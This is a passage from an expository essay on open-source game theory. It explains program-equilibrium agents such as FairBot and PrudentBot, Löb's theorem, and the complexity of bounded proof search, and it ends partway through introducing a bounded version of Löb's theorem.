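# The computational cost of proving what an unknown program will do

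## The task: deciding what a program will do from its source code

Open-source game theory studies games between computer programs that can read one another's source code. Each program receives the other's code as input, tries to predict how the other will behave, and then chooses a move. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, though the idea goes back to the 1980s. They also count institutions as possible players, since one company can read another's bylaws. Prediction is the difficult step, because source code determines what a program will do, but working that out from the code can take a great deal of computation.

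### The game

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a version with caps. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one and one than none. Each can cooperate (C) by handing over the cap or defect (D) by keeping it. Each cell in the table lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

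| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who each maximize their own score both defect and get 1, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

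In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits an agent program instead of picking C or D directly. The program takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs C or D. A computer runs both programs and assigns payoffs according to the table. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

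The game makes sense only if every program eventually outputs a move, whatever it reads. Tennenholtz guaranteed this by using a small programming language without loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restricts the game to programs that halt on one another. Three such programs are easy to write.

```
CooperateBot(X):  return C

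DefectBot(X):     return D

CliqueBot(X):     if X is identical to my own source code
                  then return C
                  else return D
```

Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because nothing a player submits will make a DefectBot cooperate. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's source code, but better outcomes become equilibria too. The simplest example is two CliqueBots. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a program with different text, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

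J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each described this program in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). The program has to refer to its own text, which it can do because a standard construction lets any program obtain a copy of its own source. Programmers call the result a quine, and logicians cite Kleene's recursion theorem. Tennenholtz also showed that, in any game, a program that plays its part when all the texts match and otherwise punishes whoever deviated can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what the others cannot stop that player from getting.

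### Why matching text is not enough

CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, and it runs very quickly because it only has to compare two files. But it responds to a program's text rather than its behavior, so two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an added comment or a renamed variable. Critch (2016) calls the test for program equality a fragile condition for this reason.

CliqueBot also defects against some programs that differ from it in more than spelling but make the same move as it does against every opponent. One such program compares its opponent's source with a stored copy of CliqueBot's source, whereas CliqueBot looks up its own. CliqueBot defects against this program because their texts differ, but the program cooperates with CliqueBot because CliqueBot's text matches the stored copy, so the program gets 0.

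A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to work out beforehand which programs belong on the list, and the program itself would take the list as given. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of open-source programs in which many entrants used looser matching, cooperating with any opponent whose code contained a string that seemed to promise cooperation. He concedes that the strategy does not quite make sense on reflection, and indeed a defector can include the same string. He still thinks such hacks can be better than nothing when a program has little computation available, which is fair, but they come with no guarantee.

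A player needs to determine how its opponent will act, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It can run that code, but two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. Alternatively, it can try to prove from the opponent's source code that the opponent will cooperate.

### What it means to prove something about a program

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and a set of rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can check it. Most authors on this topic use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. PA can express statements about programs because source code, like any text, can be coded as a number, and each step of a computation then becomes an operation on numbers. "Program X outputs C when it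 reads program Y" becomes a statement of arithmetic. One benefit, which Critch and colleagues stress, is that the two programs may be in different programming languages.

The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, and nearly everyone who works on these games assumes PA is sound.

Proofs are also texts, so PA can express statements about them. The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical statement "φ has a proof", as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, and □_k φ means "φ has a proof of length at most k". Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing the fact that φ has a proof, which is a fact about the system, with □φ, a sentence inside the system that the system may or may not be able to prove. They also distinguish three similar situations: φ has no proof within k symbols, the negation of φ has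 a proof within k symbols, and the system can prove that φ has no proof within k symbols. If the system is sound, either of the last two guarantees the first. The first guarantees neither of them within the same length limit, so a search that finds no proof does not show that the opponent will defect.

The list can now include two more agents, both from Barasz and colleagues. In the second, PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

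```
FairBot(X):       if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C"
                  then return C
                  else return D

PrudentBot(X):    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
                  and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D"
                  then return C
                  else return D
```

FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof is trivial for CooperateBot, so both cooperate. FairBot and DefectBot both defect, because a sound system cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

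The hard case is FairBot against FairBot, where each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev gave readers of the forum LessWrong a simpler version of the puzzle. A program checks every proof up to some enormous length, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. Several readers answered 0, reasoning that the program would go in circles until the search ran out. Critch and colleagues posed the two-program question, with a limit on proof length, to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. Around 95% of them also predicted that the search would fail, and so that the programs would defect.

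The guess is wrong, and the reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem and the two FairBots

Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form □φ → φ, which means "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". If PA, or any formal system that includes PA, proves such a sentence, then it also proves φ. PA does not prove all of these sentences, even though they are all true for a sound system.

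By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true" only if it can prove the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which is an open conjecture about prime numbers. This holds even though the if-then statement seems like a modest claim.

The proof is short. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. The technique that lets a program mention its own text also works for sentences. It yields a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Loosely, ψ reads "if this sentence has a proof, then φ".
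2. Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too. And since PA can verify any proof it is shown, □ψ also has a proof. Joining the two gives a proof of φ. PA can follow this reasoning itself, so PA proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By the starting assumption PA proves □φ → φ. Chaining this to the previous step, PA proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So PA has now proved ψ, and by verifying that proof it also proves □ψ.
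5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, PA concludes φ.

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Here the opponent is FairBot, so □φ → φ follows directly from the code, and PA proves it. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of φ. FairBot's search finds that proof, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev.

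This version assumes the two programs are the same, the assumption that made CliqueBot fragile. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof, for two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". From the two source codes, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, and by the two implications both are true. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and therefore, by Löb's theorem, proves "A and B".

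That argument doesn't depend on how either program looks. Slepnev's stated aim in the draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* is a program that cooperates with any similar enough implementation of the same algorithm, whatever the coding style or comments. Barasz and colleagues go further and show that two FairBots can cooperate while searching for proofs in different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common for the argument to work.

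Two copies of FairBot cooperate, although mutual defection looks equally consistent, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise defects. A program with the reverse rule defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. By the same theorem, two copies of that program defect. Critch and colleagues call it CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection".

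Barasz and colleagues criticize FairBot for cooperating with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway, so FairBot gets 2 when it could have gotten 3. Their fix, PrudentBot, has a second test that requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. It needs the stronger system for opponents like FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that FairBot will find no such proof requires assuming that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency. Using PA+1 lets PrudentBot cooperate with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

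The next table gives the payoff to the program in each row against the program in each column, when the searches have no limit on proof length.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

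### From a theorem to a computation

The code so far has used "PA proves" as if it were an instruction, but a computer can't carry it out. A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and stop when it finds the right one, but if there is no such proof, it never stops and never makes a move. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false without being run. An agent that must act needs a proof budget k, the greatest proof length it will search. FairBot with this limit is written FairBot_k. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot, both short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Critch (2016) proved a form of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, so two of these FairBots still cooperate if their budgets are large enough.

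Barasz and colleagues show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but they do not claim that it is practical. They list several artificial features of their setup, including the "intractably long computations" that even the finite versions of their agents might need for the search.

Computer scientists classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. This is the usual rough standard for a feasible computation. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, though finding that evidence may take much longer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw, which can take a long time to assemble but is easy to check.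 A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method as a famous open conjecture. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and its hardest members, the PSPACE-complete problems, are probably harder than anything in NP. Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no program can answer them correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. All these labels describe the worst case, so a particular instance of an NP-hard or even an undecidable problem may be easy.

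### What a missed proof costs

A program with limited computing resources will sometimes fail to find a proof that exists, in some cases because even the shortest proof is too long for it. How much this matters depends on what the program does when its search fails.

FairBot_k defects unless it finds a proof, within its budget k, that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues prove that, whatever the value of k, no opponent can exploit it, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. FairBot_k cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. This holds for any budget and any quality of search, so a FairBot_k with a tiny budget and a clumsy search is as safe as one with a huge budget. In the payoffs used here, it never gets less than 1. Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium once their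 budgets are large enough for them to cooperate, because a player who submits a different program against FairBot_k can get at most 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

CUPOD follows the opposite rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues consider what happens when it plays DefectBot with a proof budget of ten characters. DefectBot obviously defects, but no formal proof of this fits in ten characters, so the search fails, CUPOD cooperates, and it gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it easily finds the proof and defects. An opponent can exploit this kind of agent by defecting whenever the agent's search is too limited to find the proof.

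FairBot_k defects when it fails to prove that its opponent cooperates, so a missed proof can prevent mutual cooperation. Two FairBots with budgets of ten symbols find no proof, because ten symbols are too few even to state that the opponent cooperates. Both defect and get 1 each, whereas with a larger budget they would cooperate and get 2 each. If FairBot_k fails to find a proof about CooperateBot, which always cooperates, FairBot_k gets 3 and CooperateBot gets 0.

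The guarantee holds only if the formal system is sound, the proof checker has no bugs, and the source code that the agent reads is the code that its opponent runs. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial assumption of the setup. When these conditions hold, an opponent gains nothing by being hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues observe that FairBot_k rewards cooperation only when it is legible, meaning that a short enough proof of it exists. FairBot_k may therefore defect against a program made of "spaghetti code" even if that program would cooperate.

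## Searching through all proofs, and why it is expensive

FairBot_k needs a function that takes a statement and a proof budget k, and returns True if the statement has a proof of at most k symbols and False if it does not. Duclaux and colleagues define this function only by its output. The simplest program that meets their definition tries every possible text.

```
proof_search(k, φ):
    for each length n from 1 to k:
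        for each string s of n symbols:
            if s is a valid proof that ends in φ
            then return True
    return False
```

This program always stops with a correct answer. It needs little memory, since it can discard each string before writing the next, but it takes a long time because there are so many strings to check.

### Counting the strings

If the formal language has 64 symbols, there are 64^100 strings of length 100, which is 2^600, or about 4 × 10^180. All the shorter strings together add less than 2%.

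To check a single string, a checker compares each line with the axioms and the earlier lines. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, estimates that this work grows with the square of the proof's length. For 100 symbols that is some tens of thousands of steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a thousandth of a second. But a machine that checked 10^18 strings per second would need about 4 × 10^162 seconds to check every string of that length, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

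Faster hardware hardly helps, because each additional symbol multiplies the work by 64. A computer a thousand times faster can search proofs less than two symbols longer. A better program could build only texts in which every line follows from earlier ones. That removes nearly all the strings, but the number of valid derivations also grows exponentially with length, because at each step the program can apply several rules to many earlier lines.

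### What the length limit does to the problem

Proof search can mean any of three problems, which differ in the limit on the length of the proof. People often say about these games that proof search in general is NP-hard, without distinguishing between the three.

With no limit on proof length, whether φ has a proof is undecidable. The reason comes from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program Halts(P, x) could always correctly determine whether program P stops on input x. We could then write a second program, Contrary(P), that loops forever if Halts(P, P) returns yes and stops if it returns no. When Contrary is given its own source code, it stops exactly when Halts returns no, so Halts is wrong about whether Contrary stops on that input.

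Suppose some program could decide whether PA proves a given statement, and we give it the statement "P stops on input x". If P stops, PA proves the statement, because the record of the run is a finite calculation that PA can verify. If P never stops, the statement is false, so PA does not prove it, provided PA is sound. The program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

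This also means that no computable limit on proof length is large enough for every provable statement. If there were one, searching all proofs up to that limit would decide provability. A stronger formal system can shorten some of the longest proofs. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) recounts a theorem that Gödel stated in 1936 and that later logicians proved for length in symbols. It covers a standard series of ever stronger theories of arithmetic, starting with PA, and says that no computable function limits how much longer the shortest proofs in one theory can be than those in the next. But provability is undecidable in the stronger system too.

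Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 dissertation that undecidability extends to every property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack. The rule that agent programs must halt on one another does not remove the difficulty. Take any program P and write this agent:

```
LateBot(X):   run P for as many steps as X's source code has symbols
              if P has stopped by then
              then return D
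              else return C
```

LateBot always halts. If P stops after t steps, LateBot defects against every opponent whose code has t or more symbols. If P never stops, LateBot cooperates with everyone. So a tool that could decide whether an agent cooperates with every opponent would solve the halting problem. An agent in a match only has to determine what its opponent does against one particular program. If both programs halt, a referee can find that out by running them.

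An exhaustive search through proofs of at most k symbols always ends, so the important question is how its running time grows. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, which here includes k and so depends on how k is written. The number 100 takes 100 strokes in unary but seven digits in binary.

When the length limit is written in unary, the bounded problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. It is in NP because a proof is evidence for a "yes" answer. The proof is no longer than the row of strokes that gives the limit, so a checker can verify it in polynomial time.

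To show that bounded provability is hard, we can start from a problem in *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025): given a program M and a time limit T in unary, decide whether some input makes M output 1 in fewer than T steps. This problem is NP-complete almost by definition, since M can be the program that checks the evidence in any problem in NP. The claim that such an input exists can be stated in arithmetic. If the claim is true, PA has a proof that writes down the input and goes through the run, and the proof's length is at most a fixed power of the question's length. If the claim is false, it has no proof. So a fast method for bounded provability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved that bounded provability is NP-complete even for propositional logic, whose formulas contain only true-or-false variables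 joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not".

The word "some" in that statement is essential. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (Klingler, van der Eyden and colleagues, 2022) points out that the halting problem for an ordinary program on a fixed input becomes easy once a time limit is given in unary, because one can run the program for that many steps. The hard cases are those in which something has to be guessed. One of the paper's examples is a puzzle with a set of domino types, each with one word on top and another below. The player has to lay dominoes in a row so that the top and the bottom read the same, using each type as often as needed. The puzzle is undecidable if the row can be any length, and NP-complete if a limit on its length is given in unary. Proof search has the same structure, with lines of a proof in place of dominoes.

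When the budget is written in binary, a budget of one billion takes only 30 digits, but a proof within it can have a billion symbols, which is too long to count as short evidence. The matching class is NEXP, the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* states that the binary version of the problem about M and T is NEXP-complete, and the translation into a statement of PA works as before. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method, so the difficulty of this version does not depend on an open conjecture.

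| Question | Limit on proof length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does φ have a proof? | none | undecidable |
| Does φ have a proof of at most k symbols? | k in unary | NP-complete |
| Does φ have a proof of at most k symbols? | k in binary | NEXP-complete |

The common remark is true of all three problems, since a method for any of them would also solve the problems in NP, but it greatly understates the difficulty of two of them. It is most accurate when the agent's designer counts the proof budget as part of the size of the problem. A FairBot whose code contains the line "k = 1000000000" is an example of the binary case, because its short source code specifies an enormous search.

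The budget also has to count symbols rather than lines. A single line can be any length, so a limit on lines leaves infinitely many texts to try. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) shows that, for a standard system called the sequent calculus, even the bounded problem is undecidable if the budget counts lines.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel (1956) raised the bounded question in a letter to John von Neumann dated 20 March. He wrote that it is easy to construct a machine that decides, for any formula and any number n, whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. He asked how the number of steps grows with n for the best possible machine and the hardest formulas.

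Gödel stated that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n, or even n², a machine could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Gödel considered such slow growth "completely within the realm of possibility".

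Gödel's first reason was that the only lower limit he could see was proportional to n, which comes from adapting the proof that provability is undecidable. His second was that the saving would reduce the work from N trials to about log N, or its square, and number theorists had found savings of that size in other finite problems. In the example with 64 symbols and length 100, N is 4 × 10^180 and its logarithm to base 2 is 600. Gödel also asked about testing whether a number is prime, and computer scientists have since found a polynomial-time method for doing this.

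The letter came to light in the late 1980s. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that the letter's question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, which is whether every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

Gödel's letter states the lower limit without proof, and Buss supplied the proof. Suppose a machine could decide in far fewer than n steps whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Buss constructs a formula that is true exactly when the machine does not accept it within that time. If the machine accepts the formula, the formula is false and has no proof, so the machine is wrong. If the machine does not accept it, the formula is true, and Buss shows that it has a proof of at most n symbols, so the machine is wrong again. The laborious part is describing the machine's run in so few symbols, which Buss does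 by dividing the machine's tape into short blocks and recording their contents only from time to time.

This lower limit is weak, since a machine needs about n steps just to read a proof of n symbols. It doesn't rule out the kind of machine Gödel hoped for, though exhaustive search takes exponentially longer. Proving that no polynomial-time machine exists would also prove that P and NP differ.

In his 2021 lecture, Buss argues against Gödel's optimism on other grounds. He says that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. Part of that difficulty is deciding whether a statement has a proof of n symbols, for an n that is not excessively large. He concludes that no machine can reliably decide this in a feasible time. The argument rests on experience, and its first premise is close to its conclusion. Someone who shares Gödel's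 view can reply that mathematics has been difficult because nobody has found the right method.

### An opponent that tests a formula

The hardness result concerns statements about programs in general, but it also applies to very simple opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The following agent ignores its opponent and cooperates exactly when a propositional formula in its own code is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true.

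```
SatBot(X):   F = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)
             if some assignment makes F true
             then return C
             else return D
```

The three variables have eight possible assignments, and one that makes F true is x true, y false, z true, so SatBot cooperates. To prove this, it is enough to list the three values and check that each bracket is true. Such proofs stay short for larger formulas, because their length grows modestly with the length of F. But a formula with 300 variables has 2^300 assignments, about 2 × 10^90, and no known method for finding one that works avoids exponential time on every formula.

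If FairBot_k has a large enough budget for these short proofs, it cooperates with SatBot exactly when F is satisfiable. Anyone could then test whether a formula is satisfiable by putting it into SatBot's code and checking whether FairBot_k cooperates. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) showed that a fast test of this kind could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. So if FairBot_k always made the right move against SatBot in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

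An agent that wants to prove that SatBot defects has a harder task, because it must show that no assignment satisfies the formula, and there may be no short proof of that. If PA had a polynomial-length proof of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula, those proofs would be easy to check, and NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have easily checked evidence. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

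The example is limited because SatBot must itself find out whether F is satisfiable before it can move, so it faces the same computation as the agent that studies it. If an opponent moves after T steps, the record of its run is a proof of that move, and the length of this proof is at most a fixed power of T. But an opponent that runs quickly can be hard to analyze in another way. Suppose it reads 300 bits from a comment in X's source code as truth values for the variables of F, and cooperates if they make F true. Its move against any given program is easy to predict, but finding out whether any program can get it to cooperate requires determining whether F is satisfiable.

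### Can a search keep pace with the shortest proof?

It may be better to measure a search against the length of the shortest proof than against a limit fixed in advance. An agent could accept a long search when every proof is long, provided that it finds short proofs quickly. Bonet, Pitassi and Raz made this idea precise in the late 1990s by defining automatability. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds a proof of every provable formula in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest proof.

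PA is not automatable unless P equals NP, which we can show using SatBot. If F is satisfiable, "SatBot cooperates" has a short proof, and an automating algorithm would find it within a polynomial time limit that we can calculate in advance. If F is not satisfiable, the algorithm would find no proof by then. We could therefore decide in polynomial time whether F is satisfiable by running the algorithm up to that limit.

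PA is an expressive system, so an agent might do better to search in a simpler one. The best-studied candidate is Resolution, the basis of most modern satisfiability solvers. It works on formulas made of clauses such as "x or not y", joined by "and". Its main rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Deriving the empty clause, which is a contradiction, refutes the formula. For example, the rule derives "y" from "x or y" and "not x or y". If the formula also contains the clause "not y", the rule then derives the empty clause from "y" and "not y".

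*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proves that Resolution is not automatable unless P equals NP. The SatBot argument does not work here, because Resolution can refute every unsatisfiable formula if the refutation is allowed to be long enough, so hard and easy cases can differ only in the length of their refutations. The proof therefore converts any formula F with at most three variables in each clause into a new formula G, which has a refutation of polynomial length if F is satisfiable and only exponentially long refutations if it is not. Running an automating algorithm on G with a time limit would distinguish these cases and so decide whether F is satisfiable.

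If G has size r, either it has a refutation with fewer than r^c lines or all its refutations have more than 2^(r^(1/d)) lines, where c can be as close to 1 as one likes and d as close to 2. At those limiting values, a formula of size 10,000 would either have a refutation of about 10,000 lines or have none shorter than 2^100 lines, which is about 10^30. So it is NP-hard to estimate the length of the shortest refutation even very roughly.

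G is based on the claim "F has a refutation of length s". When F is satisfiable, this claim is false, and a satisfying assignment gives a short refutation of it. The assignment makes every clause of F true, and each step of the alleged refutation preserves truth, so every line must contain a true literal. But the last line is the empty clause, which has no literals. When F is unsatisfiable, refuting the claim means proving that F has no refutation of length s, and Resolution has no short proof of this. Atserias and Müller proved this last result for a modified version of the claim, but could not prove it for the plain version.

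By the same theorem, automation in time that grows only a little faster than a polynomial would give algorithms of similar speed for everything in NP, which would also be surprising. Some restricted searches do have reasonable time guarantees. If a formula with n variables has a refutation whose clauses all have at most w variables, an algorithm can find one in time about n^w. There is also an algorithm that takes slightly more than polynomial time for tree-like Resolution, in which a proof has to derive a line again each time it uses that line.

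Other researchers soon extended the result. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) covers a system whose lines can combine small groups of variables, and *Automating Cutting Planes is NP-Hard* (2020) covers one that reasons with inequalities between whole numbers. For Frege systems, which resemble textbook logic, the evidence depends on cryptographic assumptions. Krajíček and Pudlák showed in 1998 that Extended Frege, a version that allows abbreviations for long formulas, is not automatable if the RSA encryption scheme is secure. Bonet and colleagues obtained similar results for ordinary Frege and constant-depth Frege by assuming that another cryptographic method is secure. Constant-depth Frege limits how deeply "and" and "or" can be nested. It is still not known whether automating Extended Frege is NP-hard.

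The newest results explain why the method of Atserias and Müller has not settled this. In *The Proof Analysis Problem*, Arteche, Atserias and colleagues (2025) study the task of deciding whether F is satisfiable, given a proof that F has no short Resolution refutation. If that proof is a short Resolution proof, F is always satisfiable, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm that extracts a satisfying assignment from the proof. For Extended Frege proofs, the same task is NP-complete. Extended Frege also has short proofs of this kind for some unsatisfiable formulas, so a short proof found by an automating algorithm would not show whether F is satisfiable.

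*The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) extends this obstacle to constant-depth Frege, using a somewhat looser notion of NP-hardness in which converting one problem to another may take slightly more than polynomial time. A proof that automating these systems is NP-hard will therefore need new ideas, or at least stronger formulas in place of the claim about Resolution. These results do not make the systems any easier to search. Tree-like Resolution is the only nontrivial proof system known to be automatable in polynomial time or slightly more. If an agent switches to a weaker system, the statement it needs may also have only very long proofs there, or the system may be unable to express it.

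### Levin's universal search

In the 1970s, Leonid Levin described a search method that is, in one sense, as good as any other. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding proofs. The method runs all possible programs in parallel, rather than listing possible proofs, and checks their outputs. A program l bits long gets a fraction 2^(-l) of the computing time, so shorter programs run faster. The search stops when a program outputs a correct proof.

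Suppose a good proof-finding program p exists. Levin search will run p along with all the other programs, so nobody has to identify p in advance. Hutter gives a bound on the total time, which is at most 2^l times what p needs to find the proof and have it checked, where l is the length of p in bits. This factor is the same however hard the statement is, so people call the method optimal up to a constant factor. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds short proofs in polynomial time.

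The constant factor removes most of Levin search's practical value. For a program of only 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301, far more than the 4 × 10^180 strings in the exhaustive search for a proof of 100 symbols. For a one-megabyte prover, it is about 2^8,000,000. Levin search is never much slower than exhaustive search, because exhaustive search is itself a short program and gets a share of the running time. But Levin search is guaranteed to be faster only for proofs so long that neither method would ever reach them.

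Hutter's algorithm reduces the factor to 5 and applies to more kinds of problem. It runs only programs for which it has found proofs of correctness and running time. It finds these proofs by searching through all proofs in order of length, which adds a fixed delay that is exponential in the length of the proof it needs. An agent therefore cannot use this algorithm to avoid exhaustive proof search. *The New AI* also notes that the constants in both methods may make them infeasible in practice. Hutter is less pessimistic, and notes that others have applied Levin search successfully when they handled it with care.

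### What this leaves open for ordinary programs

NP-hardness is a worst-case label, so many individual opponents are still easy to predict. An agent can read CooperateBot's move directly from its code.

The programs people write may also be easier to prove things about than the worst case. Hutter remarks that for well-specified problems we usually invent an algorithm and prove that it works, and can often prove how long it takes. A programmer who intends an agent to cooperate with FairBot usually has an argument for why it will, and can write the code so that the argument is easy to find. There are plenty of exceptions. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number greater than 2 and below 10^100 that is not the sum of two primes, and cooperate only if there is none. The person who wrote them would not know whether the program cooperates.

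The exceptions matter most for CUPOD, which cooperates when its search fails. This gives its opponents an incentive to submit programs that are hard to analyze, so we should expect the worst case.

Exhaustive search is slow even on easy statements. It tries strings in order of length, so its running time depends on the length of the shortest proof and hardly at all on how obvious the statement is. If the proof that CooperateBot cooperates takes 100 symbols in the formal language, the search must first try more than 10^178 shorter strings. The same problem arises with the proof that two FairBots cooperate. A logician who knows Löb's theorem can write that proof out directly, and a prover that searches selectively might find it, but a program that tries every string would not reach it in any realistic time.

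## How large the proof budget must be

Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that two FairBots cooperate, but it puts no limit on the proof's length. If k is too small, FairBot_k does not find the proof and defects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, reported that some readers of the original results doubted that all of them would carry over to finite computations. Critch's answer concerns the length of the shortest proof, which determines how large k must be. The time a program takes to find that proof also depends on the search method.

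### Why both searches seem certain to fail

When FairBot_k plays an opponent as simple as CooperateBot, a record of the opponent's run is a short proof that it outputs C. A record does not work when FairBot_k plays a copy of itself, because the copy's run is a search that ends when it finds the same proof FairBot_k is looking for. A proof that recorded this search would have to contain itself and every shorter string the copy had tried, which is impossible for a finite text.

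Critch and colleagues describe two more ways people come to predict that FairBot_k will defect. Some look for a pattern in smaller budgets, as one might work backward through a repeated game, but FairBot_k always searches with budget k, so there is no smaller case to start from. Others notice that cooperation and defection both look self-consistent, and infer that no short proof can decide between them. If that were right, the search would fail and FairBot_k would defect.

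These arguments leave out proofs like Löb's, which do not follow the search step by step. They also leave out an asymmetry that Barasz and colleagues point out. A short proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but the same does not hold for defection. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so even given a short proof that one FairBot defects, it cannot rule out a proof that the same FairBot cooperates.

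### Löb's theorem with length limits

Löb's theorem starts from □φ → φ. PA can prove only □_k φ → φ from FairBot_k's code, which is weaker because it covers only proofs of at most k symbols. Critch therefore proved a version that tracks proof length, the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem. It is "parametric" because the statement contains a number k, and one proof covers all large values of k.

Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and let all logarithms be to base 2. The theorem relies on three facts about proof length, which PA can itself verify.

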